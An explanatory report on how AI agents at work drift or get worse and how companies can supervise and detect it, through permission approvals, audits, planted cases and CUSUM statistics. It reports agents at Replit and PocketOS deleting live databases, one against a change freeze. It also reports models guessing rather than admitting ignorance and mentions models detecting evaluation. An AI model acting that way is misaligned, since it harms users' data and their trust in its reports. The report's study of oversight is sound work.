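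New kinds of cases may also include more questions that the model cannot answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at such questions. In November 2026, it reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October, it had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

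Suppose a company starts selling an unfamiliar product, and the share of questions its model cannot answer rises from 5% to 15%. If the model guesses on 59% of those, wrong answers rise from 3% to 9% of all questions. If it guesses on only 4%, wrong answers rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the model declines to answer over 14% of all questions instead of about 5%. Staff would probably notice that many extra refusals, because somebody has to deal with those customers' questions.

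The test covers factual knowledge, but an agent can often look up a fact instead of relying on the model's training. The rates are therefore a better guide to how a model behaves when its documents lack the answer than to how often an agent is wrong overall. They also show that the strongest models are not necessarily the most likely to admit ignorance.

### A different model behind the same name

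Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. They found large differences between the two months in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that users never learned when or how the models had been updated.

Critics replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. In its first version, one test asked whether numbers were prime but included only primes. A model that switched from almost always answering "prime" to almost always answering "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. The criticism is fair as a point about whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but a change in behaviour can still cause problems for a company using an agent. For example, if a model starts adding a sentence of explanation to output that another program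 has to read, that program may stop working.

A comparison also has to allow for the variation in a model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) found that the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A difference of a few percentage points between two months may therefore reflect only this variation.

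Later work has found larger changes. The same paper describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The supplier can update the model behind that name without changing the name. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

Companies can often avoid this by requesting a dated version, which is supposed to stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a case in which this may not have worked. Its experiment used the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o to evaluate other agents, and measured how strongly the evaluations affected their preferences. In May 2026 the effect was large, averaging 1.18 over eight runs, but in June the same experiment gave exactly zero in all eight runs.

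The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. The difference is far too large to be chance, but OpenAI has not confirmed an update, and a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce a result of exactly zero every time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day, and the function it wrote the next day failed one. There was only one attempt each day, so ordinary variation could easily explain this.

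*Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes two ways a model name can mislead. The supplier may change how it delivers the same model, or it may redirect the name to another model. Neither change shows in the reply. A redirected name is therefore riskier in one respect than a retired one, because requests to it keep succeeding and nobody is forced to act. *Silent Updates* (2026) argues that such updates also make published evaluations less valuable, because customers may no longer be using the model that the supplier evaluated.

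### How small errors add up in long tasks

A small change in the reliability of each step matters more in a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |

Suppose drift lowers an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 98%. A company that tested 100 single steps would expect only one extra failure and would probably ignore it. But the agent would complete only 36% of its 50-step tasks, down from 61%. Most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for no more than ten steps before a person intervened, which limits the drop in completed tasks.

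The assumption of independence is a simplification, mainly because agents can correct themselves. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but notices and repairs half of these errors, its effective success rate is 99% per step. If it repairs nine out of ten, the rate is 99.8%, and it completes about 90% of 50-step tasks. The agents that read back their changes in Xu and colleagues' experiment did better than this, but most agents did not read anything back. Errors can also make further errors more likely. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models made more mistakes after seeing their own.

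Errors caused by drift are also likely to cluster, because a renamed field affects every step that uses it and no others. In an extreme case, 2% of tasks might fail at every step while the other 98% succeed at every step. The average success rate per step would still be 98%, but the agent would complete 98% of its tasks instead of the 36% the formula predicts. The formula also wouldn't show that one group of customers would get a wrong result every time.

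### Incidents at companies

The best-known accidents with agents at work happened suddenly. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent violated a freeze on all changes that Lemkin had declared and that was still in force.

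In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, and the company was down for 30 hours, according to an OECD incident-database summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). When the founder asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed instead of checking. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but the deletion does look like improvisation. Nothing suggests that PocketOS's systems had changed in a way that misled the agent.

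A case at Amazon comes closer to drift. In March 2026, after press reports about a series of shopping site outages, Amazon said that only one of them had involved an AI tool. The tool had inferred plausible but inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer had followed it without recognising the mistake. Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems should have limited the effect of one engineer's error. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before staff met to discuss it.

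None of these incidents shows an agent's work getting gradually worse over weeks or months. Even at Amazon, the failure was sudden, though its cause may have built up slowly. Gradual decline may not be rare, but it is less likely to be reported than an outage or a deleted database, which is obvious within minutes and makes a good news story. If an agent wrongly refuses one refund in 20, for example, the customers it refuses may assume that the shop's policy is strict.

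## When do people work around a system, and when do they trust it too much?

A clerk who deals with complaints all day will probably notice if an agent is refusing too many refunds, even if customers don't. The clerk could report the problem, but it may be quicker to pay a refund by hand, or to enter a returned kettle as "damaged" because the agent never refuses damaged goods. These are workarounds, ways for a user to get the job done by avoiding the official system, overruling it or giving it false information. A less attentive colleague might approve every refusal without reading it. Either way, the agent would appear from the company's records to be working well.

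### Experts who wanted to stay in control

At Nokia, the most expert users wanted the most control over their programs, like the planners who preferred to move tasks by hand. CabCon, the cable-design program, made it hard for experts to take over. Its rules could not produce the variety of cables customers needed, and because it had no graphical interface, engineers found its proposals clumsy to correct. Nurminen and colleagues thought each fault made the other worse. A mostly correct design can save an engineer time only if correcting it takes less work than starting again.

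Some customers avoided only part of a product. Inference's customers turned off the advanced features of its tool, usually before trying them. Doug Lenat blamed the tool's complexity, but Peter Friedland put more of the blame on buyers. He told the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting that the US Air Force had a couple of tools that everyone hated using, because the Air Force had bought cut-down versions without the advice needed to fit them to its work.

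XSEL, Digital's program for sales staff, helped them tailor an order to a customer's needs, then passed the order and the customer's special requirements to XCON, according to Polit. Sales staff had taken orders without such a program, so Digital had to persuade them that it was worth using. Digital involved them in the design, and the bookseller Powell's, in describing Mumford and MacDonald's book on XSEL, stresses how well this worked.

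Good salespeople may need less persuasion than poor ones to adopt an expert system. Leonard-Barton and Deschamps (1988), in *Managerial Influence in the Implementation of New Technology*, studied the users of an expert system for sales work. Those who sold less, or were less skilled at the task, felt that managers had encouraged them to adopt it, while strong performers felt no such influence. Strong performers also thought the system was easier to access, although access was much the same for everyone. Leonard-Barton and Deschamps concluded that some employees will adopt a new system as soon as it is available, while others wait for a manager to tell them to. Low use may therefore mean only that nobody has asked people to use the system. But the study relied on users' perceptions, and people who had never used the system might have given other reasons.

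Experts can also be wrong to distrust a system. Baroid, which supplied the "mud" that oil companies pump through a well while drilling, sold an expert system called MUDMAN to diagnose problems with the mud. On one North Sea well, carbonates were contaminating the mud, a problem the operator had been treating on and off for ten years. Within days, MUDMAN suggested that carbon dioxide was leaking in from the surrounding rock. The operator did not believe this at first, but an investigation confirmed it, and heavier mud kept the gas out.

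*A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use* (Sviokla, 1989) reports this as one of four cases in which MUDMAN helped solve a problem that people had failed to solve. The information came from the director of the MUDMAN project, who had more reason to remember these successes than the times when an operator rightly ignored a bad diagnosis. The operator's doubt also did little harm, because it led to an investigation rather than a refusal.

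### Why doctors override alerts

Hospitals have by far the most data on how often people overrule a system, because their software records each alert that a doctor dismisses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode 46% to 96% of drug alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that rates can still exceed 90%.

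Many of these overrides were justified. In the studies that the 2020 review covers, experts judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. For warnings that two drugs might interact, the range was 0% to 95%. Experts who rated the same overrides mostly agreed, so the wide range probably reflects differences between hospitals, their alerts and each study's standards.

A doctor who overrides an alert may be following its advice. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital and found that doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did so, they disregarded the advice in at most 37% of all alerts. However, some may have picked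 whichever reason closed the window fastest. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers two other Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%.

Doctors override more selectively when an alert is specific to the patient. Some people have genes that slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts about such patients, or 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken a drug of this kind before, but 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. Presumably they reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once could take it again. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020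 to 2024, so there was no sign that doctors were tiring of these alerts.

#### Overriding from habit

Doctors do seem to tire of other alerts. In alert fatigue, a doctor responds less to a type of alert the more often they see it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a 2018 review, notes that fatigue from one type can also make doctors respond less to others. It cites a study of two large medical centres, where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) followed one hospital for 18 months and found that overriding increased most among the doctors who received the most alerts.

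Software can produce too many alerts for doctors to read carefully. At the two Saudi hospitals, it produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each alert would spend 54 minutes reading alerts for every 100 orders.

Even so, doctors were somewhat selective in dismissing alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) examined 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Junior doctors overrode 64% and senior staff 56%.

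Doctors can be right about most of the alerts they override and still dismiss most of the alerts that call for action. In one set of dose warnings in the 2020 review, doctors overrode 93%, and experts judged 88.8% of these overrides appropriate. At these rates, out of 1,000 warnings, doctors would rightly override 826, wrongly override 104 and accept 70. Even if all 70 accepted warnings called for action, doctors would have dismissed 104 of the 174 that did, or 60%.

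### Why supervising is harder than it looks

By contrast, Nurminen and colleagues observed that Nokia's less expert users relied on a program's results "more or less blindly", and were neither very interested in the reasoning behind them nor able to analyse it. MATIAS, for example, gave staff in bank branches loan knowledge that they lacked, so the first person to see a wrong answer was unlikely to recognise the mistake.

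The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms, that automation can produce such users even where there were experts before. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator must do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Operators who seldom control a plant by hand gradually lose the skill. They also have a poorer sense of its current state, because they have not been making the decisions that led to it. But they are needed most when something unusual has happened, and handling that takes more skill than normal running. People are also bad at watching for rare faults, however motivated they are. And if a company automated a decision because a computer makes it better or faster, a person cannot easily check the computer's decisions as it makes them.

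Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant have skills they learned under manual control, which later operators will not have.

A refund clerk could lose skill in the same way. Someone who decides 50 refunds a day learns which supplier packs kettles badly and which excuses to doubt. After two years of approving an agent's decisions, the clerk may have forgotten much of this, and a new colleague will never have learned it. Programmers already use agents enough for this to matter. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it.

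Bainbridge's argument is about what people stop practising, so its strength depends on what they do instead. A programmer who spends those 20 hours studying the agent's code may keep the skill needed to judge it. Software can also let its users practise. MUDMAN let engineers simulate a treatment before using it on the well, and one engineer told Sviokla that this made him more confident in his recommendations. But he could have become more confident without becoming more skilled, and if MUDMAN had been wrong about the well, its simulation might have repeated the error.

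### What people do when an agent asks permission

Until recently, Claude Code's default was to ask users to approve each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show that they were careless, because if 99% of an agent's actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them.

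Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers to find out how many dangerous actions people would catch. The testers did programming work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic offers in place of permission requests, blocked 89% of them.

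| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, 110 dangerous commands would have got through, compared with 116 under auto mode alone. The testers would have stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode missed. We would expect them to have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands auto mode missed may also have been harder for people to recognise.

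Removing a reviewer this inattentive lets through only slightly more errors. A company that removed a clerk who caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds would let through 16% more of them, compared with ten times as many if the clerk had caught 90%.

The testers also got worse as they approved more requests. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks very much like alert fatigue, though part of the fall could be because people who click without reading are likely to reach their fiftieth request sooner.

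Anthropic has an interest in these results because it used them to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers in August 2026. The testers' own files were not at risk, and a developer with a database to lose might have read more carefully. But the researchers chose plainly dangerous commands, which should have been easier to catch than most real mistakes.

Some evidence from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm. Users also chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to the method of approval.

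#### Switching off the questions

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. A safeguard that interrupts people too often can therefore protect them less than one that rarely interrupts them.

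People who turn off approval sometimes keep supervising. In its earlier study of autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users stepping in only when needed instead of checking each action. An interruption is better evidence of attention than a click on "approve", because a user must be watching the agent to interrupt it.

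Other explanations are possible. Users who no longer reject actions in advance have to stop more of them midway, and experienced users may give the agent harder work. Anthropic also notes that some people may always have wanted the agent to act more independently but took time to change the default.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a larger piece of work. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the whole job before it starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A permission request may show only a technical command, and another may follow a few seconds later. Some users probably rejected safe plans because they disliked them, so the 39% does not measure how well users would spot a dangerous plan.

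### Unapproved tools and work done twice

Approval matters only if people use the official agent. A clerk who finds that the shop's agent handles foreign orders badly might paste the customer's message into a personal chatbot instead. The shop then has no record of the conversation and no longer controls the customer's details. The chatbot may also have no information about the shop's new returns period.

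This kind of workaround can make the official agent look better. Suppose the agent gets 98% of ordinary cases right but only 60% of difficult ones, and a tenth of all cases are difficult. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%. If staff quietly take all the difficult cases elsewhere, its measured accuracy rises to 98%, although the agent has not improved and someone still has to handle the difficult cases.

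Other staff may let the agent finish and then do the work again. If the agent saves ten minutes per case, but an employee has to spend 30 minutes redoing one case in four, the average saving is only two and a half minutes. The agent's records will still show every case as complete. Expert systems also caused duplicated work. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study in which users were annoyed at having to type in data the company already had, because the systems weren't connected to its other software.

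The employee could also pass the poor output on without repairing it. Their department then keeps the time it saved, but another department or the customer has to deal with the problems. This is easiest where nobody is responsible for reviewing AI-generated work.

### Is a workaround resistance or evidence?

Managers often treat workarounds as resistance to change. Four insurance companies tried to get more than 5,000 salespeople to use an expert system called Profiling. *Knowledge Workers and Radically New Technology*, a study of their efforts, advises managers to combine several kinds of action, consider organisational politics and manage the project's momentum. This can be good advice if the system works. Some of the sales staff whom Leonard-Barton and Deschamps studied needed a push, and the drilling operator in the North Sea would have lost out by ignoring MUDMAN.

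The hospital evidence better supports the view that a workaround shows a fault in the system. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024) notes that staff generally prefer alerts to looking up interactions themselves, so they do not simply oppose the technology. Earlier research it cites attributes high override rates to alerts with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and drug databases that disagree. Encouraging doctors to take alerts more seriously would not correct any of these problems.

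Workarounds can help show what is wrong with a system. Doctors overrode the genetic alerts mostly for patients who had taken a similar painkiller before, which suggests that the rule lacked a condition. If the hospital stopped alerts for those patients, the number of alerts would fall by 60% and doctors would override only about 4% of the rest. But the hospital would also lose 567 alerts that doctors had accepted, so the overrides are a good reason to examine the rule but do not determine how to change it.

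The timing of a workaround also matters. If doctors suddenly start overriding an alert they used to accept, drift is a likely cause. Suppose a change such as a renamed thyroid test makes half of an alert's appearances pointless, and doctors override all of those. If they normally override 40% of the alerts, the rate jumps to 70%, which somebody may notice. If they normally override 95%, it rises only to 97.5%. Alert fatigue therefore makes drift harder to detect from overrides, as well as causing doctors to miss warnings.

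A third clue is who has stopped using the system. If only the weakest salespeople avoid it, they may need training. If strong performers who took it up without encouragement go back to their old methods, the system has probably stopped being useful to them.

When clerks work around an agent, it makes sense for the company to look for a fault in the agent before it tries to change the clerks' behaviour. Reading 20 of these cases might take an afternoon. If the agent turns out to be right, the company has lost a few hours and can still offer training. But if the company forbids the workaround and the agent is wrong, customers get more wrong answers and the clerks have less reason to report them.

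### What can human approval catch?

A reviewer can catch a mistake only if the request contains evidence of it. In the earlier example of the shop's new database, the agent counted Dana's 14 days from dispatch instead of delivery. A clerk who reads "Refuse refund: 17 days, limit 14" might approve it, because the arithmetic is correct and nothing in the request shows that the agent used the wrong date. If the request also showed that the parcel arrived 12 days ago, an attentive clerk could stop the refusal.

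People review a system's decisions most reliably when there are few of them and the reviewer knows independently what the answer should be. A developer who asked for a change to one web page can recognise that a plan to rewrite the whole site is wrong, but is much less likely to notice one dangerous command after approving 50 safe ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is reasonable if such changes are rare enough to read each one properly.

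Even a careful reviewer who approves decisions one at a time will find gradual drift hard to catch. If wrong refusals rise from one in 50 to one in 20, each one can still look plausible on its own, and the reviewer may never compare this month's refusals with last month's.

Approval also cannot catch the agent's failure to propose an action. If the agent overlooks a customer's second message, no request reaches the clerk, and the customer gets no reply.

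## How can a company tell that an agent has got worse?

A company can't notice a gradual rise in wrong refusals unless somebody counts them, which requires knowing the correct answer in at least some cases. That answer can come from a stored case, a human reviewer, a later event or another model. A few methods don't need the correct answer, but they detect only signs that something has changed.

Companies have no standard procedure for telling that an agent has got worse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects practitioners' difficulties from three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners lacked agreed baselines and cases with known correct answers, and one asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The NIST team did not test any monitoring methods.

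| Method | What it measures | Drift it can catch | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Answers to stored cases | A changed model or edited instructions | New kinds of case, new correct answers, often changed software |
| Planted cases | Answers to invented cases in the live system | A changed model or connected software | New kinds of case, new correct answers |
| Random audits | Share of real cases that are wrong | All kinds, but slowly | Small changes and rare kinds of case |
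| Comparing inputs | Whether cases resemble earlier ones | A changed mix, some software changes | A changed model or new correct answers |
| Real outcomes | What happened after the agent acted | All kinds, if someone records the outcome | Errors that leave no trace |
| Missing-action alarms | Whether expected actions still happen | Changes that stop an action | Wrong actions and gradual declines |
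| Second model as grader | A model's opinion of each case | Depends on what the grader sees | Errors that do not show in its evidence |

### Stored cases and planted cases

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes a simple statistic for regression tests. It is the share of stored requests for which two versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering, acting or passing the case to a person:

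D = P(f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x))

Suppose the shop has 200 stored refund requests and a new model decides 12 of them differently. D is 6%, and somebody has to read 12 cases instead of 200, because some of the differences may be improvements. An unchanged agent can also disagree with itself, so it makes sense to run the old version twice first to measure D without any change.

*RADE* points out that the statistic cannot detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version refunds £14 and the new one £40, both count as "refund", so the shop has to compare amounts as well. Stored cases also don't reflect a new mix of customers, and they keep old policies and old database replies until somebody updates them.

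A planted case goes through the live system like a real customer's. For example, an employee could place an order through a test account, wait for the parcel and ask for a refund 12 days after it arrives. A regression test with recorded replies would have missed the fault when the shop's new database began to supply dispatch dates instead of delivery dates. A planted case like Dana's, with a slow parcel and a request near the 14-day limit, would have caught it, but one with a fast parcel and a request on day five would not, so the choice of cases matters.

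If a company plants only test cases that the agent has always got right, even one failure is reason to suspect that the agent has got worse. If a fault makes the agent fail 5% of such cases, there is a 92% chance that it will fail at least one of 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

A company could also plant a known error in a batch of invoices, much as Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their review jobs. It would have to keep the planted invoice out of its accounts. It would also have to make the invoice look ordinary, because some models can detect that they are being evaluated.

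### Has the work changed?

Neither method shows that customers have started to send different cases. Another method, which Compton and colleagues called "prudence" in the 1990s, might. Their program gave a warning when a case contained a value that had not occurred before on the same path through a set of ripple-down rules. For numbers, it recorded the range of earlier values. If the expert accepted the program's conclusion despite a warning, the program added the new value to the record. If the expert rejected the conclusion, they wrote a new rule, whose record began with that case.

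Suppose every patient on the path to "underactive thyroid" has been between 34 and 71 years old. A six-year-old would trigger a warning. If the expert accepts the diagnosis, the range widens to 6–71, and a 20-year-old will no longer trigger a warning, even though no patient between 6 and 34 has been on that path.

In the first study, prudence caught every error but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. Many of these warnings concerned test results that had nothing to do with the thyroid. The expert said he could dismiss most of them on obvious grounds and could easily have written rules to suppress them.

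The larger study replaced the human expert with a program and ran 21,822 thyroid cases. Prudence warned of 92% of errors when the simulated expert corrected every error, and 86% when it corrected only those that came with a warning, which is closer to real use. Under the second condition, about 15% of cases raised unnecessary warnings and 0.4% contained errors without a warning. Prudence did worse on board games, missing 19% of errors in chess endgames and 28% in noughts and crosses, where a square means little without the squares around it. The missed thyroid errors had a similar cause, as nearly all were in patients with several slightly abnormal results, each of which had appeared in earlier cases.

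These results show that prudence can find gaps in a young rule base, but not that it detects drift, because Compton and colleagues took the thyroid cases from a period when the data seemed stable and shuffled them. Prudence would probably have raised warnings about a new kind of patient, but it would not raise one when the correct answer to a familiar kind of case changes. For example, a refund request on day 20 looks the same before and after the shop shortens its returns period.

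#### Prudence for agents

An agent's sequence of tool calls is a reasonable substitute for an expert system's rule path. The shop could record that "look up order, then pay refund" has so far been used for refunds of £5 to £180. A refund of £900 would raise a warning, and so would one with no lookup before it. The customers' messages are harder to use because almost every one is new.

This check would have missed the wrong dates in the new database, because a dispatch date looks like any other date. Comparing whole distributions might have caught them. If parcels used to arrive two to six days after the order, and every recorded delivery date is now the day after the order, the average has changed even though no single value is unusual.

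*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a more elaborate modern counterpart, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. It predicts an agent's next step, then adds up how far each new step departs from the prediction. Across nine collections of real runs, it caught 48% to 100% of cases in which the agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of those in which the agent had received the wrong document.

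The monitor also had to be fitted to one model. After it was trained on runs by a Qwen model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs by a Llama model on the same tasks and did no better than chance at ranking good runs above bad ones. It worked well again once it was refitted on the Llama model's own runs. If a supplier replaced a model, a monitor like this might well raise an alarm, but the company could not tell from the alarm whether the agent had got worse or had only changed.

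Companies can compare outputs in the same way. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of replies and their similarity to earlier ones, because a supplier's unannounced update does not trigger alarms that count software errors. The paper estimates that such an update takes between a day and several weeks to detect.

Stable output can be misleading, though, because a model can reason consistently from a wrong figure. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models on 100-turn tasks such as keeping a budget up to date. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In the one model with complete data, repeated replies to the same question became more alike as accuracy fell, and their reasoning stayed almost as coherent as before.

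None of the five drift detectors that Şenol tried gave a reliable early warning. The decline began at the first turn, before a detector could establish a baseline, and a single conversation contains too little evidence to reveal a small drop. With a window of 20 turns and a starting accuracy of 80%, the smallest drop detectable in one conversation is about 24 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations reduces this to about five points. A company should therefore look for drift across many customers' conversations instead of in each one separately.

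### How many cases does an audit need?

In a random audit, a reviewer works out the correct answer for each case in a sample of real cases. This works best if the reviewer looks up the facts independently and decides each case before seeing what the agent did. Otherwise, the reviewer may start approving the agent's work without reading it.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 500 cases a day and normally gets 95% right. The shop wants to notice a fall to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the fall is real. Rearranging a formula that Şenol derives gives the number of audits:

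n = ((1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) / δ)²

Here δ is the size of the fall, 0.05. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The standard deviation of a single audit is σ₀ = √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.218 before the fall and σ₁ = √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.3 after it. The answer is about 150 audits. The reviewer would normally find seven or eight errors in 150 cases and would find about 15 after the fall, and the shop would raise the alarm at 12. (The formula is an approximation. With this threshold, the exact chances are about 7% and 83%.)

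At five audits a day, 150 audits take 30 days. In that time the agent handles 15,000 cases and gets 1,500 wrong, about 750 more than it would have before. At 25 audits a day, the shop would need six days, and the agent would make about 150 extra errors. If each audit takes ten minutes, the shop would spend just over four hours a day on audits instead of 50 minutes.

A random sample can also miss a problem in a small group. If 2% of cases are foreign orders, five audits a day will include a foreign order about once every ten days. The shop could audit extra foreign orders, as long as it gives them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

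### A running total of evidence

Auditing in batches of 150 wastes some of the evidence. If a batch fails to reveal the fall, which happens one time in five, the shop discards the results and starts again. On average it needs 150/0.8, or about 188 audits, to detect the fall, which take 37.5 days. The shop also waits until the end of the batch even if the first 20 audits go badly.

A running total uses each audit as it comes in. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and it became known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. *Many Steps into One* (2026) refers to the version for pass-or-fail results as the Bernoulli CUSUM. After audit t, the total is

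S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t)

where w_t is a weight that depends on the result:

- If the agent was wrong, w_t = ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693.
- If the agent was right, w_t = ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.

Each weight compares how likely the result would be at 90% success with how likely it would be at 95%. An error is twice as likely at 90%, so it is evidence of a fall. A correct answer is slightly less likely at 90%, so it is weak evidence against one. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a good year could push it so low that the alarm would be delayed when the agent got worse.

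Thirteen correct answers cancel one error. At 95% success, there are 19 correct answers for each error on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 90% there are only nine, and the total climbs by about 0.2 every ten audits. If the shop sets the alarm at 3.8, six errors in 12 audits will trigger it.

By standard approximations, this threshold gives a false alarm about once every 3,000 audits, the same rate as a 5% chance of one in each batch of 150. The table shows the average delay at five audits a day, assuming the fall comes at the start of a batch.

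| Success falls from 95% to | Batches of 150 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.5 days | 30 days |
| 80% | 30 days | 8 days |
| 70% | 30 days | 5 days |

The running total detects the small fall about a week sooner, which avoids nearly 200 errors. For a fall to 80%, which adds 75 errors a day, it reduces the extra errors from 2,250 to about 600.

The weights have to suit the change the shop wants to detect. If success falls only to 93%, the total still tends to return to zero, and an alarm comes mostly by chance. *Many Steps into One* notes that most analyses of a CUSUM with the wrong weights assume the total rises after the change, which would not be true here. The shop could choose weights for a smaller fall, but would then have to wait longer for enough evidence.

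False alarms also add up. At five audits a day, one false alarm every 3,000 audits means one every 600 days. A company that keeps 20 such totals, each with its own five daily audits, should expect one false alarm a month, and people may start to ignore them. An agent's baseline can also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn while in use. If the refund agent improved to 98% and then slipped back to 95%, a total designed around 95% would not detect the decline.

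### Real outcomes

A company sometimes learns the correct answer without an audit. The warehouse may find that a "cracked" kettle is intact, or the courier's records may contradict the agent's delivery date. Software can make some of these checks immediately. Dubey wrote a program that used the results returned by an agent's tools to recalculate the total the agent had reported. This caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs.

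The program compares the agent's answer with what the agent's tools returned, so it would accept a wrong date from the shop's new database. To catch that error, the shop needs to check the date with a source outside those tools, such as the courier.

Customer satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an agent completed its task. In *GAUGE*, a study from Amazon, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. In another test, the researchers deliberately weakened an agent, for example by cutting its runs short. Its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction barely changed. The customers were simulated and the raters only read the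 conversations. A real customer might become less satisfied when a refund failed to arrive, for example, but the survey would probably be over by then.

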